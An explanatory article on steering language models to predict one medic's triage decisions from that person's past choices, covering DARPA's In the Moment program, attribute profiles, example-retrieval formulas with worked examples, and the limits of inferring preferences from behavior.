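# Using a Person's Past Choices as Prompt Examples to Align Language-Model Decisions

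## Background: aligning a model with one decision-maker

Developers can steer a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, toward one person's way of deciding by putting some of that person's past decisions in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. They want the model to decide a new case as that person would, even where other competent people would decide differently. Much of the research concerns medical triage, the sorting of casualties when there are too many for the available staff and supplies.

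In a scenario from *ALIGN*, a software tool for comparing decision-making models (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, and a medic can treat only one of them first. Two equally well-trained medics could both read the injuries correctly and still disagree. One might treat the thief first because the worst injuries come first, while the other might start with the person who stepped in because that person has the better moral claim to help. The same small language model gave both answers, choosing the thief by default and the other patient once its instructions gave weight to moral merit.

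Medics could disagree even if no patient were a thief. This matters because a doctor might object that blame has no place in triage and that the second medic is therefore wrong. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe a medic who can use scarce supplies on several moderately injured patients or on one severely wounded patient. Many of the physicians interviewed for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* named "the greatest good for the greatest number" as their guide, but that principle doesn't settle whether the good means the number of survivors or how well they will live afterwards. Cohn and colleagues measure those two concerns separately because people differ on each.

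Some of the disagreement can be quantified. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) splits a triage decision into an estimate of the probability that a patient needs emergency care and a value judgment about the two possible errors. Let *p* be that probability and *r* be how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary referral. Referring the patient is then the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). If *p* is 30%, a clinician who thinks a missed emergency is four times as bad as an unnecessary referral has a threshold of 20% and refers the patient. A colleague who thinks the errors are equally bad has a threshold of 50% and does not. Better clinical data could help either of them correct their estimate of *p*, but they could not use it to determine what *r* should be.

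This is a problem for machine learning, which usually depends on "ground truth", a set of cases with agreed right answers, to train a system and then grade it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started a research program to address this problem. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the program's call for proposals, defines difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers frequently disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values all affect the choice. A majority vote among the medics would produce a label for each case, but it would also mark the dissenting medic as mistaken.

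### The task

The alternative is for the model to reproduce the decisions of one particular person, called the target person. A past choice is a record of a scenario, its options and the one the target person chose. Given a set of past choices and a new scenario with its own options, the model has to output the option the target person would choose.

To test whether a model is aligned with a person, researchers keep some of that person's real decisions, called held-out choices, out of the prompt. They give the model only the scenario and options for each one and count how often its answers match the person's. In the case of the thief, a model aligned with the first medic should answer "the thief" and a model aligned with the second should answer "the other patient". A match means only that the model predicted the person's choice, not that the patient would have done well.

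Matching an individual is a stricter test than fitting in with a group. DARPA took its idea for group alignment from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), an algorithm's outline counts as comparable to human work if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. By that standard, a model's answer can pass because some good medic would give it, even if the particular medic being modeled would not.

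One person may not be a good standard for alignment. *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage* warns that triage decisions by a lone physician may be erroneous, and recommends that several experts decide together where time allows. A faithful copy of one physician would include that physician's errors. DARPA's case for aligning a system with an individual rests on responsibility. The senior surgeon who runs a combat hospital would probably have to answer for whatever an autonomous system decided there, so DARPA argues that the system must be closely aligned with that surgeon before the surgeon will trust it. This explains why a commander would want such a system, but it doesn't address the problem of copied errors.

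### Attributes and target profiles

Researchers use attributes to describe how decision-makers differ. An attribute is a named consideration that people weigh differently. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses six, drawn from earlier psychology and interviews with triage experts. The evaluators of DARPA's program later worked with four others, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

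| Attribute | A person with a high value tends to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | stick to the rule, even when that seems to waste time or effort | Hu and colleagues |
| Fairness | treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or earlier actions | Hu and colleagues |
| Risk aversion | prefer the option with the narrower range of outcomes, even if its expected result is somewhat worse | Hu and colleagues |
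| Continuing care | stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones | Hu and colleagues |
| Moral desert | favor patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | Hu and colleagues |
| Utilitarianism | seek the best total outcome, which can mean rationing care to patients unlikely to benefit | Hu and colleagues |
| Merit focus | rank patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | McVay and colleagues |
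| Affiliation focus | favor patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit | McVay and colleagues |
| Personal safety | put the medic's own safety first when there is danger | McVay and colleagues |
| Search or stay | look for more casualties instead of treating the current ones | McVay and colleagues |

Attributes can conflict. Under these definitions, fairness rules out ranking patients by their earlier actions, while moral desert requires it, so the two lead to different choices of patient in the case of the thief.

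A target profile is a set of attribute values that represents a decision-maker. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) write it as a list of numbers between zero (low) and one (high). A profile may come from a real person's answers, or a researcher may make one up. Adams and colleagues used six moral attributes with seven levels each, which gave them 7⁶, or 117,649, possible profiles to choose from. Invented profiles let researchers test a method on far more kinds of decision-maker than they could recruit, though these profiles may not match any living person.

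A single number per attribute may also be too simple to describe a real person. A medic who cares most about the number of survivors might first treat the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critical cases once enough others are safe. Cohn and colleagues regard both choices as expressions of the same stable value. They therefore record each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows both where a person's choices usually fall and how much they vary.

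### Describing, showing and retraining

There are broadly three ways to convey a person to a model: describe the person's values, show the person's choices, or retrain the model.

A description of the person's values goes into the prompt as an instruction. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, for example, told models in ordinary language how much worse one error was than the other. Hu and colleagues defined each attribute and described how people high or low on it behave. This is zero-shot prompting, meaning the prompt contains no worked examples. It is quick, but somebody has to know what the person's values are and put them into words.

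Showing the model a person's past choices is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a small number of examples. It relies on in-context learning, where the model adapts its output to the examples without any change to its weights, the internal numbers set during training. The examples affect the output only while they are in the prompt.

The standard retraining method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, collects people's preferences between answers, trains a second model to predict those preferences as a score, and adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well. Adams and colleagues object that a single score can reflect preferences only on average. Versions that score several attributes can serve different users, but they need extensive training for each purpose.

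The term "few-shot" can mislead here, because the examples in a prompt are not always the target person's choices. In Adams and colleagues' system, the examples are scenarios with attribute scores already attached, which show the model how to score the options in a new scenario. A separate target profile represents the person, and a formula picks the option whose scores are closest to that profile. Evidence that such examples help is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a model can infer a person's values from their choices, since it directly concerns scoring.

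### Why use examples

The main reason to use a person's choices is that people often cannot state their own trade-offs. A medic may be unable to say how many moderate injuries outweigh one grave one, yet will choose when a scenario requires it. People may also endorse a general rule but decide against it when faced with two particular patients. Cohn and colleagues assume that decision-making traits cannot be observed directly, so they supplemented questionnaires with scenarios designed to bring out each trait. However, people may decide differently at a desk than under fire, so DARPA required scenarios with "psychological fidelity", meaning that they put people under the same mental pressures as the real situation.

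Data are also scarce, because experienced triage officers are few and busy. DARPA planned for a pool of perhaps three to five trusted decision-makers in its evaluations, capped the questions at hundreds in total for each field, and ruled out methods that need large numbers of interactions with people. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they settled for fewer and used a statistical smoothing method to compensate. A few dozen answers are too little data to retrain a model well, but they fit easily into a prompt.

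Finally, the examples in a prompt can be swapped at once to align the model with a different medic. This is useful in military operations, where the commander's intent may shift in the middle of an event. DARPA contrasts combat with driving, where the rules of the road change little from day to day and a developer can reasonably decide in advance how much risk a car should take.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) quotes Matt Turek, who managed the program, as expecting that triage would need "approaches that do not rely primarily on training data", which can be brittle. Language models only partly fit that expectation. Prompting avoids the need to train on triage decisions, but the underlying model was trained on an enormous amount of data and has leanings of its own in every case.

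### DARPA's In the Moment program

DARPA announced In the Moment in March 2022 and named the research teams in June 2023. The program now aims to find out whether aligning a system with an individual affects people's willingness to delegate high-stakes decisions to it. The original call concerned systems that decide without a human reviewing each decision, so delegation here means handing over the decision itself. (The program's current page uses "super intelligence" where it used to say "AI", following a September 2026 executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term.)

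The work has four parts: measuring how people decide, building algorithms that can match them, evaluating the results, and advising on policy, law and ethics. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology took on the measurement, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research the algorithms, and CACI the evaluation. Much of the triage research comes from these contractors. Hu, Adams and Ravichandran work at Kitware, Cohn at Soar Technology and McVay at CACI. DARPA barred any one contractor from both building and evaluating, which gives some protection against teams grading themselves. However, the evaluation team's presentation lists researchers from Kitware and Raytheon BBN as co-authors.

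In the first phase of the 2022 plan, algorithms would match a group of trusted people in triage for small military units. In the second, they would match one individual in mass-casualty events. The second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, but it differed from this plan. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as extending the work to cybersecurity.

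DARPA originally planned to measure trust through a blind comparison. Triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one and a human colleague, without knowing which was which, and say to whom they would delegate. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials in October 2025, using DARPA's methods. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers first measured each participant's attributes, then presented the decisions of a "lead medic" who either shared those attributes or did not. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The trials examined, among other things, whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. In the American program, McVay and colleagues report that closer alignment was associated with more trust and delegation.

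### Three open questions

People may delegate more to a system that decides as they do. One difficulty in building such a system from a handful of past choices is selecting which ones to show the model. A medic's record might include another road accident, in which nobody was at fault, and a shooting in which the gunman was among the wounded. The accident resembles the case of the thief more closely, but the shooting probably reveals more about how the medic treats blame.

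A few examples may fit several different explanations of how the person makes decisions, but each additional example takes more of the person's time and more space in the prompt.

The hardest question is whether the model follows the person's reasons or only repeats the pattern of their choices. Suppose that in five examples a medic treats the less injured patient first, each time because the other patient caused the accident. A model might infer that blame matters, or only that the less injured patient goes first. Both rules give the same answers in cases that resemble the examples. But when nobody is to blame, a model following the second rule would wrongly choose the less injured patient.

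## How past choices are selected and placed in the prompt

A developer who wants a model to decide the case of the thief as one particular medic would has to pick a few of that medic's past choices and write them into the prompt. In the picking step, called retrieval, software searches the case bank, the stored collection of the medic's past choices, for the entries that should help most with the new scenario. The mechanics are simple enough to work through by hand, but defining what makes a past choice helpful is harder.

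### Searching a case bank

Besides the past choice itself, an entry in the bank may include the person's reasons, or labels for the attributes that the scenario tests.

To make the bank searchable, the software uses a language model to turn each scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Adams and colleagues use BERT, an older and much smaller language model from Google. The software can embed the stored scenarios once and save the results, so it only has to process the new scenario when it arrives.

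The software then compares the new scenario with every stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If *q* is the embedding of the new scenario and *xᵢ* is the embedding of past scenario *i*, then

sim(*q*, *xᵢ*) = (*q* · *xᵢ*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*xᵢ*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the result. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

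Top-*k* selection ranks the past choices by this measure and keeps the *k* highest:

*S* = top-*kᵢ* sim(*q*, *xᵢ*)

Finally, the software writes the chosen cases into the prompt, adds the new scenario and its options, and asks the model for a decision.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* that the similarity measure compares only the inputs. In a bank of triage choices, the search therefore compares the scenarios and ignores what the medic decided. This prevents the software from favoring cases where the medic made a particular decision, but it also means the software can't identify which decisions reveal something about the medic.

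Embeddings mostly capture the topic of a text, so a search based on them can miss the past choices that reveal most about a person's preferences. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks what kind of movies they might like, based on the ones they have mentioned. A standard embedding search found a message naming two films the user loved. The paper's own method found a less similar message praising "fleeting moments and bittersweet encounters", which revealed a taste for romance. Because this example was chosen to illustrate the method, it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Triage scenarios look especially prone to the problem because nearly all of them mention patients, wounds and scarce supplies, while the moral question may depend on a few words about a detail such as who started a fire.

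### Other ways to choose

The simplest alternative is to choose examples at random. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025), which tests prompts with up to 128 examples, describes random selection as widely adopted for such prompts. A developer with only 30 answers from a medic might skip selection and include them all. Random selection is also a useful baseline, since a more elaborate rule is worth using only if it performs better. A later section compares the rules' measured effects.

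The software can also filter past choices by attribute. If the new scenario is mainly about blame, the software keeps only the past choices that involved blame and ranks those by similarity. Someone has to label the cases first, and a strict filter excludes any relevant case that lacks the right label.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, Rauch, Addison and colleagues, a research team in DARPA's program, propose comparing a new decision with past ones that match both the current situation and how the decision-maker thinks. Their design uses case-based reasoning, an older AI technique that adapts the solution of a similar past problem, and doesn't depend on prompting a language model. They argue that people will more readily accept a recommendation that reflects their own traits than one based on similar cases alone.

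A weighted sum is one way to get both kinds of match in a prompt. The following formula is an illustration, not the rule of any system described here:

score(*i*) = *w* · sim(*q*, *xᵢ*) + (1 − *w*) · rel(*i*)

Here rel(*i*) is the attribute relevance of past choice *i*, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the choice bears on the attribute at stake in the new scenario. The weight *w* sets how much similarity counts, from *w* = 0, where only relevance matters, to *w* = 1, where the formula is ordinary similarity ranking.

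Relevance has to be measured separately, and one possible measure is the gap between the options' scores on the attribute. In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues describe a scenario in which a medic must choose between treating a soldier from the medic's own unit and treating an enemy fighter. On "ingroup bias", the tendency to favor one's own side, treating the soldier scores 100 and treating the enemy scores 10. Because the gap is 90 points, we could learn a lot about the medic's loyalties from either choice, and rel(*i*) could be 0.9. If both options had scored 50, we would learn nothing about those loyalties from the choice.

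#### Coverage and redundancy

The rules so far score each past choice separately. A developer can also put conditions on the set as a whole.

Adams and colleagues, in their tests on general moral questions, use the five scenarios closest to the new one but require the set to include every possible level of the attribute in question. Five scenarios can cover all seven levels because each has at least two separately scored responses, giving at least ten scores in total.

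The requirement makes sense for a model that has to give scores. If every example had a score between 50 and 83, the model would have little guidance for scoring a response that deserved a zero. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) makes the same criticism of similarity search in scoring tasks with images, where it picks redundant examples that miss part of the range. The equivalent for a medic's choices would be to include decisions that went each way, such as one to treat the worst injuries first and one not to.

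Gupta and colleagues also address redundancy, in their work on AI agents that carry out errands in apps for email, payments and shopping. The top-ranked examples may each be relevant but together can leave out something the agent needs. Their method scores each piece of the new task's text by its best match anywhere in the chosen set, then repeatedly adds the example that raises the total score most. An example that matches the same pieces no better than those already chosen adds nothing to the total. A good set of examples should show every step of an errand. A triage decision has no such steps, but it may involve several attributes that no single past choice covers.

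*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) uses a method from 1998 called maximal marginal relevance, which subtracts a penalty for resembling an example already in the set. After the first pick, the software adds the case with the highest value of

*λ* · sim(*q*, *xᵢ*) − (1 − *λ*) · max sim(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where the maximum runs over the cases *j* already chosen and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that diversity methods of this sort work only on the surface of the embedding space. Two cases can look different and still be equally useless.

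### A worked example

Suppose a medic has six recorded choices, and the new scenario is the case of the thief, who is the more badly injured of the two patients. The numbers in this example are invented, and each embedding has three numbers, while real ones usually have hundreds. The new scenario's embedding is (2, 1, 2).

For the icy-road crash, with embedding (6, 2, 3), the products add up to 12 + 2 + 6 = 20. The two vectors have lengths 3 and 7, so the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. The last column of the table uses the weighted sum with *w* = 0.75.

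| Past scenario | The medic chose | Embedding | Similarity | Relevance to blame | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy-road crash: two drivers, neither at fault | The worse-injured driver | (6, 2, 3) | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Bus crash: two passengers | The worse-injured passenger | (6, 3, 2) | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.68 |
| Shooting: a badly wounded gunman and a bystander | The bystander | (3, 6, 2) | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
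| Fuel fire: the worker who caused it, badly burned, and a colleague who fought it | The colleague | (1, 8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Ambush: a soldier from the medic's unit and an ally, equally hurt | The soldier from the medic's unit | (0, 3, 4) | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Building collapse: stay with a patient or search for others | Stay | (6, 3, −2) | 0.52 | 0.0 | 0.39 |

If the prompt has room for two examples, retrieval by similarity selects the two crashes. The medic treated the worst injuries first in both, so a model that copies them would probably treat the thief. Retrieval by relevance selects the shooting and the fuel fire, where the medic passed over the person who had caused the harm, so the model would probably treat the other patient. The medic, the bank and the new scenario are the same in both cases, so the difference in the likely answer comes from the retrieval rule.

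Selecting by relevance alone doesn't show whether blame or injury guided the medic, though, because in both the shooting and the fire the blameless patient was also the less injured one. The weighted sum selects the shooting and the icy-road crash. That pair is more informative because the crash shows that the medic puts the worst injuries first when nobody is to blame.

With these numbers, any weight *w* from about 0.72 to 0.86 selects the mixed pair. A lower weight selects the shooting and the fire, and a higher one selects the two crashes. A developer would have to set *w* by testing it on held-out choices, which uses up some of the medic's scarce answers.

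A coverage rule would select the same mixed pair without relevance scores. The rule would require one case where the medic treated the worse-injured patient and one where the medic didn't, and the most similar cases of each kind are the icy-road crash and the shooting.

Maximal marginal relevance does less well here. With *λ* = 0.5, it picks the icy-road crash first and then rejects the bus crash because its similarity to the first pick is 0.98. It next picks the ambush, which scores 0.11, over the shooting, which scores 0.01. The ambush is different from a car crash, but it is about loyalty to the medic's own unit and has little to do with blame.

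### Writing the prompt

A short prompt with the mixed pair might read as follows:

> Predict which option this medic would choose.
>
> **Past decision 1.** Two drivers crash on an icy road. Neither is at fault.
> Options: (A) the driver with severe bleeding; (B) the driver with a broken arm.
> The medic chose: A
>
> **Past decision 2.** A gunman wounds a bystander and is then shot.
> Options: (A) the gunman, who has a chest wound; (B) the bystander, who has a leg wound.
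> The medic chose: B
>
> **New decision.** A car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief.
> Options: (A) the thief, who has the worse injuries; (B) the other person.
> Answer with A or B.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a real prompt with much the same layout, used to predict which of two chatbot replies a user will prefer. For each retrieved choice, the prompt gives the conversation, both replies and the user's pick. It then gives the new conversation and its two candidate replies. The prompt tells the model to look for patterns in the user's history and to use the past selections "as a reference if relevant", so the model can ignore a poor match.

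Examples usually go before the new case, but they don't have to. Gupta and colleagues place whole worked examples early in the prompt and short excerpts at the end, because models tend to give more weight to text near the end. The order of the examples and the balance of A and B answers can also affect the output, as a later section explains.

#### Rejected options

Zhang and colleagues' prompt includes the reply that the user turned down. Including the rejected option matters even more in triage. "The medic treated the bystander" could describe almost any medic, so the decision is informative only if the prompt also mentions that a gunman with a worse wound was waiting.

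A developer could save space by listing only the chosen actions, but the prompt would then show acceptable decisions without the trade-offs involved. Such a list could convey a person's writing style, but it would poorly convey how much weight a medic gives to blame.

#### Reasons

The prompt could also include the medic's reason for each choice. "The bystander, because the gunman caused this" would show whether the medic decided on the basis of blame or the lighter wound. But giving reasons takes more of the medic's time and again requires the medic to state trade-offs, which people find difficult, so the explanations may be incomplete or wrong.

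Some developers get the reasons from someone else. Adams and colleagues tested their method on two public datasets and needed a reason for every example score. One dataset, the Moral Integrity Corpus, contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies, and it already included short moral rules written by crowd workers. They put these rules into a template to produce sentences stating that a reply agrees or disagrees with a particular rule, such as one about the importance of religious belief.

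The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings of chatbot replies for qualities such as helpfulness but no written reasons, so Adams and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral-7B, to generate them. They gave it a question, a reply and the start of a sentence, such as "The response is very unhelpful because", and had it continue the sentence for up to twenty words. For one reply to a request for a limerick, the model's reason for "very unhelpful" was that the reply didn't follow the AABBA rhyme scheme. Their public code includes the script for generating these reasons.

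The Mistral model already had the human rater's score when it wrote the reason, and it would presumably have produced a reason for a different score too. Its sentence therefore justifies the score but isn't evidence of what the rater was thinking. In the final prompt, the sentence appears beside the human score as part of an example answer. This is a fairly small problem when the examples only illustrate what a helpful reply looks like. Adams and colleagues suggest having people check the generated reasons in future work.

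A wrong reason supplied by a model would be a much bigger problem with a medic's past choices. Suppose the medic treated a bystander rather than the gunman because the gunman seemed unlikely to survive, and a model supplied the reason "because the gunman was to blame". The prompt would attribute to the medic a principle they never expressed. A model that followed this principle might still predict the medic's choices correctly in most shootings, since the two reasons often lead to the same choice. The error would show up only when the guilty patient was likely to survive.

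Zhang and colleagues also have a model infer reasons, but with more safeguards. They show it the chosen and rejected replies and ask for a lasting preference that would explain the choice. They tell it to return an empty answer if it can't reasonably infer one. A related prompt includes an instruction not to guess. Models don't always follow such instructions, so a developer who uses inferred reasons should at least label them as inferred in the prompt.

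### Choice examples and scoring examples

Much of the published triage work uses scoring examples, which show how strongly each option expresses an attribute, rather than choice examples, which show the option someone took. A scoring example doesn't indicate which option anyone would take.

Adams and colleagues wrote a scoring prompt and a choice prompt around the same question, from somebody who wants to force their husband to make friends. One reply recommends threatening to break up, and the other recommends a serious conversation. The scoring prompt gives the first reply 17 out of 100 for care and the second 67, with a reason for each score. The choice prompt contains an instruction to pick the reply that strongly demonstrates care, and its example answer is the serious conversation.

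The scores come from the crowd workers' annotations. Each annotation counts as +1 if the reply agrees with a moral rule about care, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 otherwise. Adams and colleagues add up three annotations, which gives a total between −3 and 3, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The threat to break up disagreed with two rules about care, so its total of −2 becomes 1/6, or 17 out of 100. This score describes the reply and doesn't measure whether a particular person would give that advice.

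The person comes in only through the target profile. To find the option closest to that profile, the system measures the straight-line distance between the scores *sₐ*(*o*) of each option *o* and the person's target values *tₐ*, taking in every attribute *a*:

*d*(*o*) = √( Σₐ (*sₐ*(*o*) − *tₐ*)² )

In the triage version, the scoring prompt defines the attribute, gives the relevant examples and then presents the scenario. In one illustration, the target for ingroup bias is 90. The model scores treating patient A at 100 and treating patient B at 0, so the system chooses to treat patient A, whose score is closer to the target.

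| | Choice examples | Scoring examples |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt shows | The option somebody took | A score for each option on one attribute |
| What the model produces | A decision | Scores for the new options |
| How the system reaches a decision | The model picks an option | A formula compares the scores with the target profile |
| What changes for a different medic | The examples | The target profile |

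The scoring approach lets the developer use the same examples for every medic and reuse the model's stored scores with a new profile without running the model again. The model's own preferences also have less influence, because it never makes the final choice. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) presents this separation of evaluation from decision as a way to let people review and challenge a recommendation.

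The main disadvantage of a target profile is that somebody has to name its attributes in advance. If a medic tends to treat children first and no attribute covers age, the profile can't represent that habit. Examples of the medic's past choices could convey the habit even if nobody had noticed it, provided that the retrieval rule selects the right cases and the model picks up the pattern.

Choice examples don't always come from a real person. In Adams and colleagues' choice prompt, the "correct" answer is the option that best fits an invented target profile. The test shows what a model does with examples of a known profile, which are easier to interpret than a real person's record but also more consistent.

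### What the ALIGN code does

Kitware's ALIGN software has used several of these methods under similar names. Ravichandran and colleagues demonstrate alignment through instructions alone and list few-shot examples among their planned additions. But the code's documentation, Kitware's *ALIGN System*, already listed "Comparative Regression + ICL + Template ADM" as an aligned decision-maker for DARPA's first phase. "Regression" here means predicting scores, "ICL" is in-context learning and "ADM" is the automated decision-maker. The name matches the scoring method, in which examples help the model rate the options.

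A developer can add a new decision-maker to ALIGN by writing a function called choose_action. Its named inputs are the scenario's current state, the available actions and an optional alignment target. The function has no named input for a person's past choices, but it accepts extra information, so a developer could supply a case bank that way.

A sample configuration in the code asks for five "positive samples" and five "negative samples". These appear to be repeated answers from the model, not good and bad examples for the prompt. Hu and colleagues used prompts without examples because they lacked alignment data for triage. They sampled answers under opposite instructions. To align a model with high fairness, they counted each answer given under the high-fairness instruction in favor of the option it chose, and each answer given under the low-fairness instruction against its chosen option.

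Kitware also predicts which attributes are relevant. It added this step in the second phase of the program so that its system could handle several attributes at once. Kitware describes the step as part of the decision algorithm, but the predictions could also help to choose examples, as in the weighted sum above.

McVay and colleagues built some of their target profiles from human participants' answers, using four attributes together. These profiles then guided the system's decisions. If the prompt contained the answers instead, the model would have to infer what a medic's choices have in common.

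## Theory: what a few choices can reveal about a person

A past choice helps a model only if it rules out some possibilities about the person who made it. If every kind of medic would have made the same choice, it reveals nothing about the medic who did, however closely the old scenario resembles the new one. The example below shows this with an invented medic who weighs only two considerations, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

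### A medic with two considerations

Suppose a medic ranks patients by the severity of their injuries, from 0 to 10, and by whether they belong to the medic's own unit, which counts as 10 for a member and 0 for an outsider. Severity gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and membership gets the rest. (This *w* is unrelated to the retrieval weight in the previous section.)

priority = *w* · severity + (1 − *w*) · membership

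The medic treats the patient with the higher priority. If the outsider's injuries are worse by *g* points, the outsider comes first when *w* · *g* is greater than 10(1 − *w*), which is the same as

*w* > 10/(10 + *g*)

The model doesn't know *w*. It has three past choices and a new scenario to predict.

| Scenario | Own-unit patient's severity | Outsider's severity | The medic chose | What follows |
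|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside bomb | 8 | 5 | The own-unit patient | Nothing, since every *w* fits |
| Helicopter crash | 5 | 8 | The own-unit patient | *w* is below 0.77 |
| Barracks fire | 1 | 9 | The outsider | *w* is above 0.56 |
| New case: roadside bomb | 4 | 9 | ? | The outsider comes first only if *w* is above 0.67 |

A search by embedding similarity would probably rank the earlier roadside bomb first, because the two texts share a setting and most of their vocabulary. But in that case the own-unit patient was also the worse injured, so both considerations favored the same person and the choice reveals little about *w*. In the crash and the fire the considerations conflicted, and the medic's two choices together narrow *w* to about a fifth of its original range.

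That is still not enough to decide the new case. If every remaining value of *w* is equally likely, the chance that the medic picks the outsider is 48%, so the model's answer would be a guess or reflect its own biases. Even a hundred more choices like the first roadside bomb would not settle any of the remaining whole-number gaps. The best next question for the medic would have a gap of about 5, because the answer would cut the remaining range nearly in half. Two or three questions chosen this way would settle every whole-number gap.

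Real choices show a similar effect. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and asked a language model to predict their choices in similar pairs. Some pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better. The model predicted 65% of choices correctly with no information about the person, 68% after seeing two easy choices, and 71% after seeing two hard ones. It also reached 71% from people's written descriptions of their preferences. The differences are small, and lotteries are much simpler than triage. But the model saw two choices in both cases, so the improvement from 68% to 71% came from which choices it saw.

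### A rival rule

The calculation so far assumes that the medic's choices follow the weighted formula. The medic might instead follow a simpler rule and treat the patient from their own unit first unless the outsider's injuries are critical (a severity of 9 or 10). This rule also fits all three past choices.

The two rules lead to different choices when the own-unit patient has a severity of 6 and the outsider a severity of 9. The gap is only 3, so the weighted rule favors the own-unit patient for any *w* below 0.77, while the critical-injury rule favors the outsider.

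Such disagreements are rare enough to miss. With whole-number severities, there are 121 possible pairings of an own-unit patient and an outsider. In 66 of them the own-unit patient is at least as badly hurt, so the weighted rule picks that patient for any *w* below 1. The choices in the crash and the fire settle 33 of the other 55 and leave 22 open. The critical-injury rule gives the same answer as the weighted rule in 89 of the 99 settled pairings, so a model that had learned the wrong rule would still give the right answer about 90% of the time.

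This can happen with far more than three choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) simulated a consistent decision-maker in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of kidney allocation. The simulated decision-maker gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer, or in a tie to the one with the larger number of elderly dependents, and so on through five features. They applied this policy to sessions of 60 patient pairs, fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. On average, two models agreed on only about 89% of the pairs. Because the policy never changed, the disagreement came from the limits of 60 choices and of the fitting methods.

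An ordered list like this one is a realistic alternative to a weighted sum. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models tend to use one by default, letting a single attribute decide kidney cases where people would weigh several against each other.

### Why behavior alone doesn't fix preferences

More choices could distinguish between those two rules, but a different ambiguity would remain even if the model had seen every choice the medic will ever make.

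Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. It represents wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the problem of "degeneracy", in which a large set of reward functions would all make the observed behavior the best possible. A reward of zero for everything is always in the set, because it makes all behavior equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the largest margin. This convention is sensible, but it is an assumption the researcher adds to the data.

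That work assumes that the person acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the problem is much worse because people make mistakes. They divide behavior into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof is trivial because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward.

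The helicopter crash, where the medic treated the less injured comrade, has several explanations of this kind:

- The medic values comrades and acts on that competently.
- The medic wants to treat the worst injuries first but underestimates how badly strangers are hurt.
- The medic follows a drill and has no preference.
- The medic wants to save outsiders first and gets it backward every time.

The last explanation is absurd, but it fits the choice as well as the others do.

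When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "The medic wants to do whatever the medic does" needs almost no code beyond the behavior itself. A sensible explanation also has an exact opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and always acts against those wants. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones. They support this with informal arguments, such as how much detail a full account of human biases would need.

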